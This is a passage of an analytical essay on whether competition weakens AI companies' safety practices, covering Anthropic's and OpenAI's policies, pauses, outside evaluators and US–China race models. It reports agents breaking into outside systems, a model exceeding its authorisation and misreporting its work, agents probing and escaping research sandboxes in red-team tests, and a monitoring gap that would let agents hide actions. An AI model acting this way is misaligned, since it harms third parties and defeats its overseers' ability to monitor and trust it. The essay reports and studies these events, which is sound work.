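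But Anthropic also writes that this situation "has not yet arisen". It withdrew the promise because it expected a dangerous race, not because a careless rival had already overtaken it. Such an expectation is enough to cause racing dynamics, but the change is evidence only of what Anthropic feared its rivals would do.

### When Anthropic would still wait

The policy keeps some commitments that depend on competitors. They concern "highly capable" models, which for now means models that could make two years' worth of AI progress, at the 2018–2024 rate, in one year.

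| Situation | Anthropic's commitment |
|---|---|
| Anthropic has such a model, or soon will, and has clear evidence that no competitor will soon have one | Delay as needed until it can argue strongly that catastrophic risk is contained, or until it no longer believes it has a significant lead |
| Anthropic has strong evidence that every competitor with such a model, or about to have one, can make that argument | Delay as needed until its own protections are at least as good |
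| Anthropic has strong evidence that a competitor uses a much better protection, which Anthropic could match at similar cost | Make a significant effort to match it, but not necessarily delay |

The table has no row for a close race against a rival with weak protections, the case that most worries people who want a common rule. The policy can preserve existing restraint, but it gives no company a reason to be the first to show it. If two evenly matched companies adopted the policy and both could already make a strong case for safety, each would have to stay as careful as the other, but if neither could make that case, neither would have to wait.

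What Anthropic gave up is easy to overstate. In version 3.0, the company promises to maintain or improve its existing protections against biological and chemical weapons. Version 3.0 also adds public risk reports every three to six months, and Anthropic's board must approve any report that relies heavily on the argument that rivals' models would pose the danger anyway. The old promise was also less firm than it looked. *Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, a personal post by an Anthropic employee, points out that the company could always revise the policy, and that earlier versions warned it might do so if other developers didn't make similar commitments.

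Anthropic withdrew a promise but kept the protections it was using. However, in the model of Bueno de Mesquita and colleagues, rivals slow down when one firm convincingly commits to slowing down, so withdrawing a commitment could speed up the whole race even if the firm's own practices stay the same. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.4* (July 2026) still has an appendix of commitments related to competitors.

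### OpenAI's clause about rivals

OpenAI made its safety requirements depend on competitors ten months before Anthropic did. In April 2025 it updated its Preparedness Framework, which sets out how it manages severe risks, to let it adjust its requirements if another developer releases a high-risk system without comparable safeguards. *Updating our Preparedness Framework* says OpenAI would first confirm that the risks had changed, announce the adjustment publicly, check that it didn't meaningfully increase the overall risk of severe harm, and keep its own safeguards "at a level more protective".

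This makes some sense for misuse. Suppose 100 people want help with a weapon and OpenAI's safeguards stop all of them. A rival then releases an equally capable model without safeguards, and 90 of the 100 would switch to it if OpenAI refused them. OpenAI's safeguards now stop only 10 people, so relaxing those safeguards adds much less danger than it would have before.

The reasoning is weak when the danger is that a company loses control of its own model. Another developer's carelessness doesn't make OpenAI's agents less likely to break into someone's servers, and two careless developers are more dangerous than one. If every leading company had a similar clause, a single careless competitor could lead them all to lower their requirements.

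OpenAI has promised to announce any use of the clause, so outsiders should know if the company uses it. In August 2026, after its own models caused an incident, OpenAI instead tightened its requirements and said it would revise the framework.

Critics of the 2025 update also objected that OpenAI had made it voluntary, rather than mandatory, to test models for their potential to spread disinformation and undermine democracy (Fortune, 2025). That is closer to an actual cut than the clause is. Competition could explain it, but so could a change of mind about the risk, and Fortune notes that a persuasive chatbot isn't necessarily dangerous.

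### Shorter tests

The most direct allegation is that OpenAI has significantly shortened its safety reviews since it released GPT-4. The Decoder's *OpenAI updates risk framework to assess advanced AI capabilities* mentions reports of this. If OpenAI did so to keep up with rivals, that is what the argument for coordination predicts.

However, a shorter review isn't always weaker. The updated framework relies on automated tests supplemented by in-depth reviews, and software can finish in hours what testers once did by hand in weeks. A company can also begin testing before a model is finished, although it may then miss faults that appear in the final version. To judge whether safety suffered, we would need to know which tests OpenAI dropped, whether the testers had the released version, and whether they finished early enough for their results to stop the release.

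The length of a review is also a poorer guide to its quality now that models more often recognise tests. OpenAI ran into a related problem in the summer of 2026. Its *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (2026) describes limited internal use of a model trained to work on long tasks. The model failed in new ways that the existing pre-release tests had not caught. OpenAI paused access, wrote new tests based on the failures, and added monitoring before it let staff use the model again. Running the existing tests for longer might not have helped, because they measured the wrong things.

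### What people who left have said

Jacob Coxon resigned from Anthropic in September 2026, after three years of research on the early stages of model training there and at OpenAI. Nairametrics' *Anthropic researcher quits, warns AI labs are ‘gambling with our lives’* (2026) quotes a thread in which he wrote that neither company was acting responsibly. Yet Axios' *Scoop* (2026) reports that he had not seen Anthropic compromise safety to outlast its competitors. He was worried about what it would do later. Mint's *Researcher Jacob Coxon who warned 'AI could kill us all'* reports that he said in the same interview that people under pressure to race have to cut corners or "skip steps in the oversight process".

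Coxon's two statements are compatible. A company can keep every safety measure it has and still be reckless, if those measures were never enough for what it is building. He seems to have had little financial reason to exaggerate, since he left before any of his Anthropic shares vested, though he still held equity in OpenAI. But he had been at Anthropic for only four months, a short time in which to see standards slip.

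Joe Benton left Anthropic's safety team about two weeks before Coxon's resignation. In *Why I left Anthropic’s safety team to hold AI companies accountable*, Benton (2026) claims that competition "pushes every frontier company to underinvest in safety". He describes safety researchers who feel trapped because, if they stop, less conscientious people will take their place. He doesn't name a measure that Anthropic dropped because of a rival. To test his claim, we would have to compare what companies spend on safety now with what they would spend if they had no competitors. Nobody has observed a frontier AI company without competitors.

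According to Fortune (2026), Evan Hubinger, who still works at Anthropic, publicly confirmed one of Coxon's claims, that people at the company earnestly believe AI could kill everyone. Competition is a plausible reason for them to keep developing AI anyway, but their belief isn't evidence that the company has cut any particular protection.

### Pauses without an agreement

In the same months, OpenAI and Anthropic both slowed down or added safety measures, though their rivals had not agreed to do the same.

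After OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face's systems in July, the company stopped using its frontier models in research clusters wherever they could run code or reach the internet through tools. It soon restored a more limited way to run code, then reviewed its other workloads one by one. Early evidence that Astra might have hacking abilities at the level OpenAI calls Critical added to the urgency. The interruption therefore went beyond the two-week halt in reinforcement learning. OpenAI wrote that its new security standards had caused "great cost and delays to frontier research". But other research and work on customer products continued, according to Fortune's *OpenAI says it paused AI training for two weeks* (2026).

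Anthropic had a similar problem. Its models had broken into three organisations' systems during tests, after a configuration error gave them internet access. Associated Press' *Anthropic researcher resigns with warning about the dangers of AI development* (2026) reports that both companies paused some evaluations while they added monitoring and other protections. Neither had agreed to wait for the other, but each slowed some of its work while its closest rival was also distracted.

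OpenAI paused again in September, when a research model exploited another configuration error and gained limited internet access. This time it stopped training its most capable models. It then had teams of AI agents try to escape from its research environments, and they found previously unknown software flaws that let them move between systems and reach the internet. OpenAI fixed the flaws and restarted reinforcement learning and internal use of its frontier models on 1 October, 11 days after the pause began, according to The Tribune's *OpenAI resumes frontier AI model training after 11-day pause over security concerns*.

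The Straits Times' *OpenAI resumes frontier AI training after security overhaul* (2026) reports that OpenAI announced the restart only on 23 October. A competitor that was holding back because of OpenAI's pause and relied on public statements could have kept waiting for three weeks after OpenAI resumed. Outsiders couldn't be sure about the repairs, either. Earlier in the year, METR and Redwood Research, another AI safety organisation, had found several weaknesses in OpenAI's internal systems, including one that agents could have used to hide hundreds of their actions from monitoring. OpenAI told the two organisations that it had fixed every flaw affecting its production safeguards, but they had not verified this.

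### The model OpenAI didn't release

In late September OpenAI also cancelled the release of GPT-6.1 Astra. *OpenAI reportedly cancels GPT-6.1 Astra's release over deceptive behavior* (Moon, 2026) cites a New York Times report that the model didn't meet the company's safety standards. OpenAI said the model wasn't good enough at staying within what it was authorised to do, or at telling users what work it had done. Its successor, GPT-6.2 Astra, came out nearly two months later, on 17 November (Bloomberg, *OpenAI Unveils New Astra AI Model After Scrapping Prior Release*, 2026).

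By then Anthropic was selling Claude Fable 5.2. InfoCity's *OpenAI представила флагманские модели GPT-6.2 Astra и Sol* (2026) reports that GPT-6.2 Astra beat it by 5.5 percent on Agents' Last Exam, a test of multi-step professional work, at a twentieth of the cost. These are OpenAI's own results. If they are roughly right, skipping a release didn't make OpenAI fall behind, although test scores don't measure how many customers it lost while they waited.

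The episode also shows the limits of this kind of restraint. OpenAI withheld a model that behaved badly, but it didn't stop at that level of capability. GPT-6.2 Astra is the first model it has released publicly with a "High" rating for AI self-improvement, meaning the ability to speed up AI development. For that release, OpenAI extended its monitoring and tightened its filters for dangerous requests.

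In the same month, Anthropic postponed its next main training run by at least six weeks, longer than OpenAI's two pauses in reinforcement learning combined.

### Rivals, investors or something else

A company that has competitors may cut safety for reasons other than competition. The next table lists possible reasons and the evidence that would support each.

| Possible cause | What we would expect to see |
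|---|---|
| Rivals | The company tests for longer when a rival's release slips, and cuts testing most on products with close substitutes |
| Investors | Cuts come shortly before funding rounds and stock market listings, even when no rival is close |
| A lower estimate of the risk | Internal estimates fall before the cut, and the company also drops measures that cost it almost nothing |
| Plain cost | The company restores the measure when it becomes cheaper, whatever its rivals do |

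Anthropic says it changed its policy because of its rivals, and the commitments it left in place make this more believable. A company that only wanted to save money would have had little reason to promise delays when its rivals are careful or far behind. But those situations may be rare, so the promises may not constrain it much.

The document also contains signs of other causes. Anthropic writes that it can't yet specify which tests and protections future models will need, and that its earlier lists of required controls were too rigid. This change of view about what a company can sensibly promise in advance might have weakened the policy even without competitors.

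The size of the alignment tax also matters, and it depends partly on rivals. For AI that can automate research, Anthropic recommends security strong enough to stop the most capable attackers outside any credible industry-wide safety regime. Developers inside such a regime would not have to defend their models against one another. A common rule could therefore reduce the alignment tax as well as impose it on everyone.

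It's hard to separate pressure from investors and pressure from rivals, because investors care about a company's position in the race. Both companies were preparing to sell shares to the public when Coxon resigned. OpenAI later postponed its listing until 2027, and it released GPT-6.2 Astra days before Anthropic's listing. OpenAI may have chosen that date because of pressure from a rival or to impress investors in its current funding round, or the model may just have been ready then. Investor pressure alone doesn't easily explain why Anthropic postponed a training run, since the company announced the delay in the same month as its listing.

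Pauses need the same scrutiny, because a company may pause to protect itself from lawsuits and regulators. OpenAI has told more than 100 organisations about unauthorised activity by its agents. If it had carried on as before and its agents had broken into another company, OpenAI would have struggled to claim that the harm was unforeseeable. It also has legal duties, and its Frontier Governance Framework explains how its safety practices fit a California law on frontier AI and the European Union's code of practice. If legal exposure caused the pauses, they support Askell and colleagues' view that liability can make restraint worthwhile, but they are poor evidence that companies hold back without legal pressure.

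One way to test this is to look for cases where a company paused after a worrying internal result that had harmed no one outside it. The decision about GPT-6.1 Astra comes closest, since OpenAI cited the model's behaviour and not any harm it had caused. But a model that exceeds its instructions and misreports its work is also a bad product, so OpenAI may have been protecting its sales.

Dated internal records would settle more of these questions than public statements can, because they would show how much testing the safety staff asked for, how much they got, and how managers explained the difference. The public evidence is lopsided because companies have good reason to announce a pause but no reason to announce that they skipped a test.

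### How much loss will a company bear alone?

Premise 3 of the argument for coordination is that competitors will not accept the disadvantages of safety measures unless their rivals do too. Taken literally, this is false, because OpenAI and Anthropic have both accepted delays of several weeks without a binding agreement. But the break-even rule for delay implies that a company would accept such delays even if it cared only about winning safely.

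Suppose a company has one equally matched rival, each month of delay cuts its odds of winning by 7 percent, and losing is as bad for it as a disaster. If OpenAI's pauses of two weeks and 11 days delayed its progress by their full length, they lowered its chance of winning from 50 to about 48.5 percent. For a company that puts the risk of disaster at 10 percent, that loss is worth accepting if the pauses lower the risk to about 7 percent. Anthropic's six weeks would have to lower it to about 5 percent. Both reductions in risk seem possible, now that models have broken into other companies' systems.

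On the same assumptions, this company should refuse any delay of three months or more, even for a measure that removed all of the danger. Every training delay for which the two companies have announced a length is shorter than that. We therefore can't tell from the record whether either company would wait alone for six months or a year, which is the kind of delay that matters if alignment turns out to be hard.

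Anthropic's policy is the best available evidence on that point. The company declined to promise an open-ended delay when a careless rival is close behind, even before any rival had tested its willingness to delay. This record fits well with a narrower version of the premise, that a leading developer will delay a few weeks on its own, especially after an incident, but won't commit in advance to a delay that could make it lose the race.

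## Does a "race to the top" on safety work?

Anthropic has long argued that competition can raise safety standards as well as lower them. If a company sells some of the best models and takes more care than its rivals, they should come under pressure to be as careful. Anthropic calls this a *race to the top*. Amodei has described it as setting an example that pushes other companies to do the right thing. He has said that "the gravitational pull you exert is so great" if you can lead the industry and still work safely.

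That pull could come from customers who pay for reliable models, or from researchers who prefer careful employers. A company that adopts a safety measure might also show regulators that the measure is feasible, and rivals might copy it to avoid looking careless. Dubach's *Two Anthropics* mentions hiring, credibility with policymakers and copying by rivals as benefits of staying at the frontier. If these pressures are strong enough, a careful company loses less than the argument for coordination assumes, and its rivals soon bear the same burden.

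### Customers who pay for safety

In April 2025 OpenAI withdrew an update that had made ChatGPT flatter its users, days after releasing it. Its chief executive, Sam Altman, had promised fixes "asap, some today". *Don't rely on a race to the top* cites that promise as an example of customer pressure, and adds that once one company fixes a problem like this, competition pushes the others to fix it too.

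*Market Incentives for AI Safety Investment* (Tsoy, 2026) models this kind of pressure. One provider sells access to a language model to several competing businesses, such as travel agencies that want a chatbot. The chatbot sometimes makes mistakes, such as giving bad legal advice about a cancelled booking, and the agency faces fines or a damaged reputation as a result. Both the provider and the agencies can pay for safety training to make mistakes rarer.

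Suppose that doubling the amount of safety training, *S*, halves the cost of mistakes. An agency then chooses *S* to minimise *Ab*/*S* + *λS*, which gives

*S* = √(*Ab*/*λ*).

- *b* is the cost of mistakes per sale when *S* is 1.
- *λ* is the price of a unit of safety training.
- *A* is the profit an agency loses when its cost per sale rises by one unit.

Competition affects *A*. An agency whose chatbot makes fewer mistakes has lower costs, so it can take customers from the other agencies. That is a gain for the agency but not for the industry as a whole. By Tsoy's formulas, *A* is larger than it would be if the agencies maximised their joint profit, by a factor of

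(2 + *γ*(*m* − 2))/(2 − *γ*),

where *m* is the number of agencies and *γ* measures how similar their products are, from 0 to 1. With five agencies and a similarity of 0.8, the factor is about 3.7, and each agency's model gets about 1.9 times as much safety training as would be best for the industry's profits.

But more competitors don't always make the product safer. With more agencies, each one sells less, so it has less to gain from avoiding mistakes. At the same level of similarity, going from two agencies to ten reduces the safety training behind each agency's chatbot by 38 percent, unless the provider makes up the difference.

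The provider has a weaker incentive. Suppose a safer model would save each of ten agencies $100,000, and the provider can bargain for half of that in higher fees. It would earn $500,000, so it would pay for safety training that costs $400,000 but not for training that costs $600,000, even though the agencies would save $1 million in total. The provider invests more when it has more customers, because one round of training benefits all of them. But the agencies respond by cutting their own spending, and the final product gets safer only if the provider invests so much that the agencies stop spending.

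The competition in this model is between the provider's customers, while a race to the top needs competition between providers. Tsoy discusses that case only briefly, and expects rival providers to drive down fees without changing safety investment, as long as it is hard for customers to switch. So the model supports the idea that customers pay for safety, but not the idea that competition between Anthropic and OpenAI makes either safer.

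It also leaves out catastrophic risks. The agencies pay to avoid mistakes that cost them money, but have no such reason to prevent harm to strangers. If a fault costs each of ten agencies $10,000 and costs the public $50 million, the agencies together will pay at most $100,000 to have it fixed. Higher fines can narrow this gap, but they also make the business less profitable and so discourage investment in it. Moving existing liability from the agencies to the provider achieves nothing in the model, because the provider recovers the money through its fees.

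### Does the market already reward alignment?

In *AI Has Been A Race to the Bottom, Towards Alignment*, Rinehart (2026) thinks the market is doing much better than this. He argues that the pressure to release new models has given companies a powerful reason to build better alignment tools. His main evidence comes from Petri, which runs automated audits like the ones that made Leike optimistic. He writes that in Petri's results for 2025, models from Anthropic, Google and OpenAI became substantially more aligned, while xAI was "a different story altogether".

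Rinehart gives no figures. He quotes Leike, who says the audits gave Anthropic its first alignment metric to "hill-climb on", meaning its researchers could adjust their methods until the score improved. This helps improve the models, but it makes the score weaker evidence that they have improved in ways the audit doesn't measure.

Misbehaviour could also have fallen for reasons other than competition. xAI sold its models in the same market as the other three companies, so market pressure evidently wasn't enough by itself. If customers were driving the improvement, we would expect flattery, which users notice, to have fallen faster than sabotage, which they rarely see. We could test this with Petri's results for separate kinds of misbehaviour.

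Rinehart also borrows an argument from the political scientist Aaron Wildavsky, who held that societies become safer mostly by trying things, making mistakes and correcting them. On this view, stopping development would stop the learning. The argument is persuasive when the mistakes are small enough to recover from. Rinehart accepts that the trend may not continue as models become much more capable.

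Customers can reward alignment only if they can compare it between models. OpenAI and Anthropic took a step towards making this possible in August 2025 by publishing tests of each other's models. According to PYMNTS's *Anthropic and OpenAI Evaluate Safety of Each Other's AI Models*, Anthropic found OpenAI's o3 and o4-mini at least as well aligned as its own models overall, but saw worrying behaviour in GPT-4o and GPT-4.1, especially when users wanted help with something harmful. Customers therefore could not rely on Anthropic's reputation for safety to tell which company's models behaved best.

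### Staff and regulators

If researchers prefer careful employers, we would expect them to move from careless companies to careful ones. But Coxon and Benton both resigned from Anthropic in 2026, and both warned about the industry when they left. Their departures may have had more effect than a quiet move to a rival would have. The Los Angeles Times article *AI rivals found rare agreement on safety* reports that the leaders of several companies called for slower development in the days after Coxon's warning.

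Staff can also apply pressure from inside, but only if they feel free to speak. OpenAI dismissed three employees in the autumn of 2026. CNBC's *AI's quiet safety gatekeepers are stepping into the spotlight* (2026) reports that two of them, Mikita Balesni and Tomek Korbak, believe they were dismissed over how they had communicated with outside safety evaluators. OpenAI disputes this and says the three broke its rules on sensitive information. Balesni wrote that former colleagues were now afraid to speak. Internal pressure can also weaken if the most safety-minded researchers all go to one company, because its rivals lose the people who would have argued for copying its safety practices.

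The effect on regulators is easier to see. Anthropic published its Responsible Scaling Policy voluntarily in 2023. Two years later, California passed a law requiring the largest AI developers to publish a safety framework and follow it, and lawmakers could point to companies that already had one. When a voluntary practice becomes law, the race to the top ends in a common rule, and careful companies no longer have to rely on their rivals' goodwill.

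### How safety policies spread

OpenAI published the first version of its Preparedness Framework in December 2023, three months after Anthropic's policy, and Google DeepMind published a similar framework in May 2024. That month, at a summit in Seoul, 16 companies promised to publish their own frameworks by February 2025. They also promised to define what level of risk would be intolerable, and not to develop or deploy a model if they couldn't keep its risks below that level. Four more companies joined later.

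By METR's count, 12 of those 20 companies had published a policy by the end of 2025. xAI met the deadline only with a draft, and finished its policy six months later. Adoption was fast for a voluntary practice, but Anthropic's example was not the only cause. The British government had asked companies for safety policies before its own 2023 summit, and METR had been urging developers to adopt them.

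Companies have adopted safety documents more readily than the promise not to build a model that is too dangerous. They can also copy each other's exceptions as easily as safeguards. Anthropic has dropped its promise to pause, and OpenAI may relax its requirements if a rival is less careful.

Independent ratings show that the results have been uneven. The Future of Life Institute, which campaigns against the dangers of advanced AI, has a panel of outside experts grade the leading developers. Between July and December 2025, OpenAI rose from C to C+ and Google DeepMind from C− to C, while Anthropic stayed at C+. The gap at the top was closing, as would be expected in a race to the top. But xAI, Meta and the Chinese developers all remained at around D or below, and no company got more than a D in either round of grading for its plans to control AI that could threaten human survival. The grades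 depend partly on judgement, and the institute has strong views about how developers should behave.

### A promise that OpenAI copied

The clearest recent case of imitation began on 12 September 2026, when Amodei announced that Anthropic would give outside evaluators "ongoing, employee-like access", with offices, badges and company laptops, whether or not its rivals did so. Altman called this a great idea and said OpenAI would do the same. By the end of the month, Google, Meta, Nvidia and SpaceXAI (formerly xAI) had joined both companies in a voluntary accord at the White House. All six pledged to work with "an independent external auditor or evaluator", according to NPR's *This is how evaluators test if an AI model is safe* (2026).

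Turning the promise into contracts was harder. Anthropic first named the consulting firm Accenture as an evaluator, although the two already ran a joint business group and Anthropic would pay for the work. Tom's Guide's *OpenAI and Anthropic have a plan to stop AI from going rogue* mentions an open letter in which evaluators argued against such commercial ties. Reuters' *Anthropic grants outside evaluator METR employee-level access in AI safety push* reports that Anthropic and OpenAI had both sought significant control over what evaluators could publish, though Anthropic became more flexible as talks went on.

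On 14 October, METR published its own proposal for how evaluators should work. The next day, Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) announced that the company had started to give a METR team employee-like access. OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments* followed on 16 November, with four evaluators: METR, Apollo Research, Transluce and Goodfire. Apollo has six people, as many as METR has at Anthropic, working at OpenAI for four months. Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* describes a project of only six weeks.

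| Evaluator | What it can examine | What it can publish |
|---|---|---|
| METR at Anthropic | Roughly what Anthropic's own risk assessors can see, except customer data, legally privileged information and model architecture | Its findings, without approval; Anthropic can require narrow redactions, and METR can question them publicly |
| SecureBio at Anthropic | The part of a risk report that covers chemical and biological weapons | Only what Anthropic approves |
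| Apollo Research at OpenAI | Selected models, training data and monitoring records, and staff chosen by OpenAI | Two reports; OpenAI can ask for redactions of confidential material, but not just because a finding is unfavourable |
| Transluce at OpenAI | OpenAI's internal alignment tests, with models, documents and researchers approved in advance | Findings for OpenAI and the public |

METR's work at OpenAI focuses on the company's largest reinforcement learning run, and OpenAI acknowledged in a footnote that the scope was "less expansive" than METR had proposed, according to Mother Jones' *OpenAI's "independent assessment" doesn't look independent at all* (2026). Goodfire's findings are mainly for OpenAI's researchers. In *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, the blogger Mowshowitz (2026) welcomes the voluntary programme but concludes that it does not fulfil Altman's pledge.

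NPR's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026) also found the programme much more restrictive than Altman had promised. Sydney Von Arx, who founded the safety research group Nightingale, told NPR that none of the evaluators could read OpenAI's internal Slack messages. If an employee who isn't on the approved list contacts Apollo's team, the team has to involve OpenAI before any substantive conversation. OpenAI replied that evaluators can ask to speak to more people, that no standards exist yet for this kind of work, and that it expects to deepen the relationships.

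OpenAI copied Anthropic within about two months, but it copied the more visible parts more fully than the rest. The public can easily see that a company has invited evaluators, but has a much harder time seeing whether those evaluators can talk privately to a worried engineer. The contracts partly correct for this. Apollo Research's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026) stresses Apollo's right to explain publicly the conditions and limits of its work, which lets outsiders compare one company's terms with another's.

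OpenAI may have had reasons other than reputation for its programme. California sued the company in the week of the announcement, over the Hugging Face attack and dozens of other incidents. ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms* reports that OpenAI linked the assessments to the White House accord in its announcement. But Altman made his promise more than two weeks before the accord, on the same day as Amodei's, so Anthropic's example probably explains the promise better than it explains the eventual contracts.

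Outside scrutiny has already produced results. METR published reviews of two sections of Anthropic's August risk report in October and November, and between those reviews it described weaknesses in OpenAI's monitoring. It is less clear how much protection this gives, and a practice can spread through the whole industry before anyone knows how well it works. Alex Mallen of Redwood Research told NPR that it is very hard to make test results informative beyond the specific settings tested.

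### When imitation isn't enough

A careful company has to compete at the frontier to influence its rivals, but its presence may speed them up. Anthropic argues that powerful AI is coming anyway, so it is better for safety-focused companies to be among the leaders than to leave the frontier to others. Whether this is right depends on how much the extra competitor worsens the race.

Suppose three companies are racing, and whichever wins has a 40 percent risk of causing a disaster. A fourth company enters with a risk of only 20 percent and a one-in-four chance of winning. If the other three don't change their behaviour, the overall risk falls to 35 percent. If they cut safety to stay ahead and their risk rises above about 47 percent, the overall risk is higher than before the fourth company entered. If they copy the newcomer's safety practices and reduce their risk to 35 percent, the overall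 risk falls to about 31 percent. Anthropic has clearly both influenced its rivals' practices and given them a strong competitor. Nobody has measured which effect is larger, since that would require knowing how the others would have behaved without Anthropic.

Imitation also does little about developers who don't take part. Suppose five developers each have an independent 10 percent risk of causing a disaster, for a total risk of 41 percent. If four of them cut their risk to 5 percent, the total falls to 27 percent, and if they cut it to 1 percent, the total falls to about 14 percent. It can't fall below 10 percent unless the fifth developer improves too. Partial imitation is still well worth having for preventing accidents, but it helps much less against misuse, because people can switch to the fifth developer's model.

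The companies that set the example also get to decide what counts as good practice. Aidan Gomez, who runs the Canadian AI company Cohere, objected that under Amodei's plans a few powerful companies in one country would end up agreeing on the standards, the Los Angeles Times reports. Elham Tabassi of the Brookings Institution, a think tank, said outside auditing is "company-controlled" until the commitments are firm and public. Amodei doesn't rely on example alone, since he also asked for government regulation in the essay that announced the evaluators.

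### Why delays don't spread the same way

Companies have the most reason to copy a rival's safety measure when it is cheap, visible to outsiders, and valued by buyers. Fixing a chatbot that flatters users meets all three conditions. Inviting evaluators costs a large company little money and is easy for outsiders to see, but it risks exposing secrets, which may be why the companies argued most about publication. Protection against a rare catastrophe may be invisible to buyers and worth little to any one of them, so a company is likely to copy it only if it is cheap or regulators are watching.

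A long delay is different because a rival gains by not copying it. Suppose two companies of equal size are ready to release new models, and one waits three months to do more safety work. As in the earlier example, it loses customers worth 3 percent of its revenue during each month of the delay. If they all go to the rival, the rival's revenue is 9 percent higher by the end of the third month. To match the delay, the rival would have to give up those customers, and few buyers would appreciate having to wait for a better product.

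Anthropic's policy makes a similar distinction. It commits the company to try to match a rival's much better protection at similar cost, but not necessarily to delay. A company might still slow down after a rival does, if it fears a disaster enough and trusts the rival to keep waiting. These incentives are the ones in Fudenberg and Koh's model of pacing, and they don't depend on customers or reputation.

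## What changes when companies race inside rival countries?

A US law could make every US developer test new models for three months, but it couldn't bind developers in China. The voluntary accord that six US companies signed at the White House doesn't bind developers in China either. Companies in this position are in a *nested race*, a race inside a country that is racing another country.

Fear of a foreign rival can stop a government from using the power it has over its own companies. The Straits Times' *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026) reports that Trump agreed with China's president, Xi Jinping, in September 2026 to set up an alert system for AI incidents, but said he was reluctant to add guardrails because he wanted to preserve US leadership. Companies make the same argument. Arbel and Tokson (2026), in *The AI Race Isn’t Real*, quote a lobbyist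 who opposed state AI laws because they would "only slow us down" against China. So a country can fail to adopt a domestic rule even if each of its companies would be willing to wait if the others did.

### A worked example

Suppose two US companies, A and B, are developing similar systems. A could finish today, B in one month, and their best Chinese rival in four.

If A waits alone, it can wait up to one month before B passes it. If a US rule delays A and B equally, the US can wait up to four months before it loses its lead. B is only three months ahead of the Chinese company, so it might lobby for a shorter delay. For the US companies to wait longer than four months without being passed, the Chinese company must wait too, which requires an international agreement.

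A delay may lower a company's chance of winning even if no rival passes it, because a shorter lead leaves less room for bad luck. Under the earlier break-even rule, the delay is worthwhile if the chance of avoiding disaster rises by a larger factor than the chance of winning falls. As before, we assume that losing is as bad for A as a disaster. The table shows how far a safety measure would have to reduce a 20 percent risk of disaster to justify the delay.

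| Length of delay | Loss of odds against each rival per month | Required risk if A waits alone | Required risk if A and B both wait |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 month | 7% | Below 16.1% | Below 18.3% |
| 3 months | 7% | Below 7.4% | Below 14.4% |
| 1 month | 63% | No reduction is enough | Below 18.2% |
| 3 months | 63% | No reduction is enough | No reduction is enough |

The last column also applies to the US government if it doesn't mind which of the two US companies wins. In the milder race, a domestic rule more than halves the risk reduction A needs to accept a three-month delay. In the sharper race, A wouldn't wait even a month alone, but the government could reasonably make both US companies wait a month to cut the risk by about two percentage points. It would still refuse a three-month delay, even if that removed all the risk. If the Chinese company also had to wait, nobody's chance of winning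 would change, and any reduction in risk would justify the delay.

A government's willingness to regulate depends on how far ahead it thinks its companies are and how much it thinks losing a month would matter.

### How long is the national lead?

If the US lead in the example were two months instead of four, A could wait at most two months under a domestic rule, which is only one month longer than it can wait alone. If the lead were two weeks, the rule would give A no extra time, because the Chinese company would be a closer rival than B.

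Publication and theft can shorten a lead quickly. If published methods let the Chinese company do its remaining four months of work in two, the lead shrinks to two months. If spies steal A's finished system, the lead lasts only until they get it running. Waiting also gives thieves more time, so if the chance of theft is 10 percent each month, A has a 34 percent chance of losing its system during a four-month wait. Arbel and Tokson consider AI models easier to steal than nuclear secrets because the models are stored in private companies' networked data centres.

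Some evidence fits a four-month lead, including the average gap Epoch AI found between the best closed and open-weight models. Arbel and Tokson describe an earlier case in which the Chinese company DeepSeek released its reasoning model R1 four months after OpenAI released o1. AI Futures Project, by contrast, thought China would need about a year to catch up if US companies stopped.

The gap between open and closed models is an imperfect measure of the gap between China and the United States. Some open models are American, including Meta's Llama family, and a Chinese company may keep its best model closed. Developers in both countries also have unreleased models. A country that can match a model on a benchmark may still lack the chips to run millions of copies. AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026) reports that Treasury Secretary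 Scott Bessent said China's effort to build its own chips was "probably many years behind". Bessent isn't a neutral judge, because he leads relations with China for an administration that restricts chip sales, but a four-month gap in model scores is compatible with a much longer gap in manufacturing.

Scores also don't show how a developer caught up. Training one model on the outputs of another, known as *distillation*, can save a lot of research. Anthropic has reported that the Chinese companies DeepSeek, Moonshot AI and MiniMax used about 24,000 fraudulent accounts to collect more than 16 million exchanges with its models.

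This matters for a pause because a rival that depends on copying has less to copy when the leader stops releasing models. Suppose the US lead is *L* months, and a share *k* of China's progress comes from copying recent US releases. If US companies stop for *t* months, the lead shrinks to

*L* − (1 − *k*)*t*,

so it lasts for *L*/(1 − *k*) months. With a four-month lead and no copying, that is four months, but if half of China's progress comes from copying, it is eight. The real figure would probably be lower, since Chinese companies could go on learning for a while from models already released. Still, easy copying has opposite effects on the case for a domestic rule. It makes the lead short to begin with, but it can also make a pause cost less than one month of lead per month of waiting.

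A government can also lengthen its lead by slowing the other country down. Three days before Trump met Xi in Shenzhen on 19 November 2026, the US Commerce Department further restricted China's access to advanced AI chips, including chips that Chinese companies rent in overseas data centres. In the worked example, such controls would give A and B more time, but they may also make the international agreement harder to reach. China's Commerce Ministry threatened countermeasures that week, according to The Straits Times' *Xi embraces Trump as China’s best option to contain chip row*.

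### When would a state pause?

*Are we Doomed to an AI Race?* models two states that each choose between racing to superintelligence and pausing. A state that races and wins has a 15 percent risk of causing a catastrophe. A state that pauses can still win, without that risk. Each state gets 1 if it wins safely, 1 − *W* if its rival wins safely, and −*C* if there is a catastrophe. *W* is the winner's advantage, so when *W* is 1, the loser gets nothing. *C* is how bad a catastrophe is compared with how good winning is.

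Racing while a rival pauses helps a state as much as an extra 0.15 of capability. How much this raises its chance of winning depends on *σ*, the uncertainty about what it takes to build superintelligence. If *σ* is 0.1 and the two states are equally capable, racing while the rival pauses raises a state's chance from 50 to 82 percent.

Let *q* be the rival's chance of winning when both states make the same choice. If the rival pauses, a state does best to pause too when

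*C* ≥ *W*(1 − *e*<sup>−0.15/*σ*</sup>)*q*/0.15 − 1.

If the rival races, a state does best to pause only when

*C* ≥ 0.85*W*(*e*<sup>0.15/*σ*</sup> − 1)*q*/0.15 − 1.

For equally capable states with *W* = 1 and *σ* = 0.1, these thresholds are 1.6 and 8.9. A government that thinks a catastrophe is five times as bad as winning is good should therefore pause if its rival pauses and race if its rival races. The next table compares this case with one where a state is well ahead.

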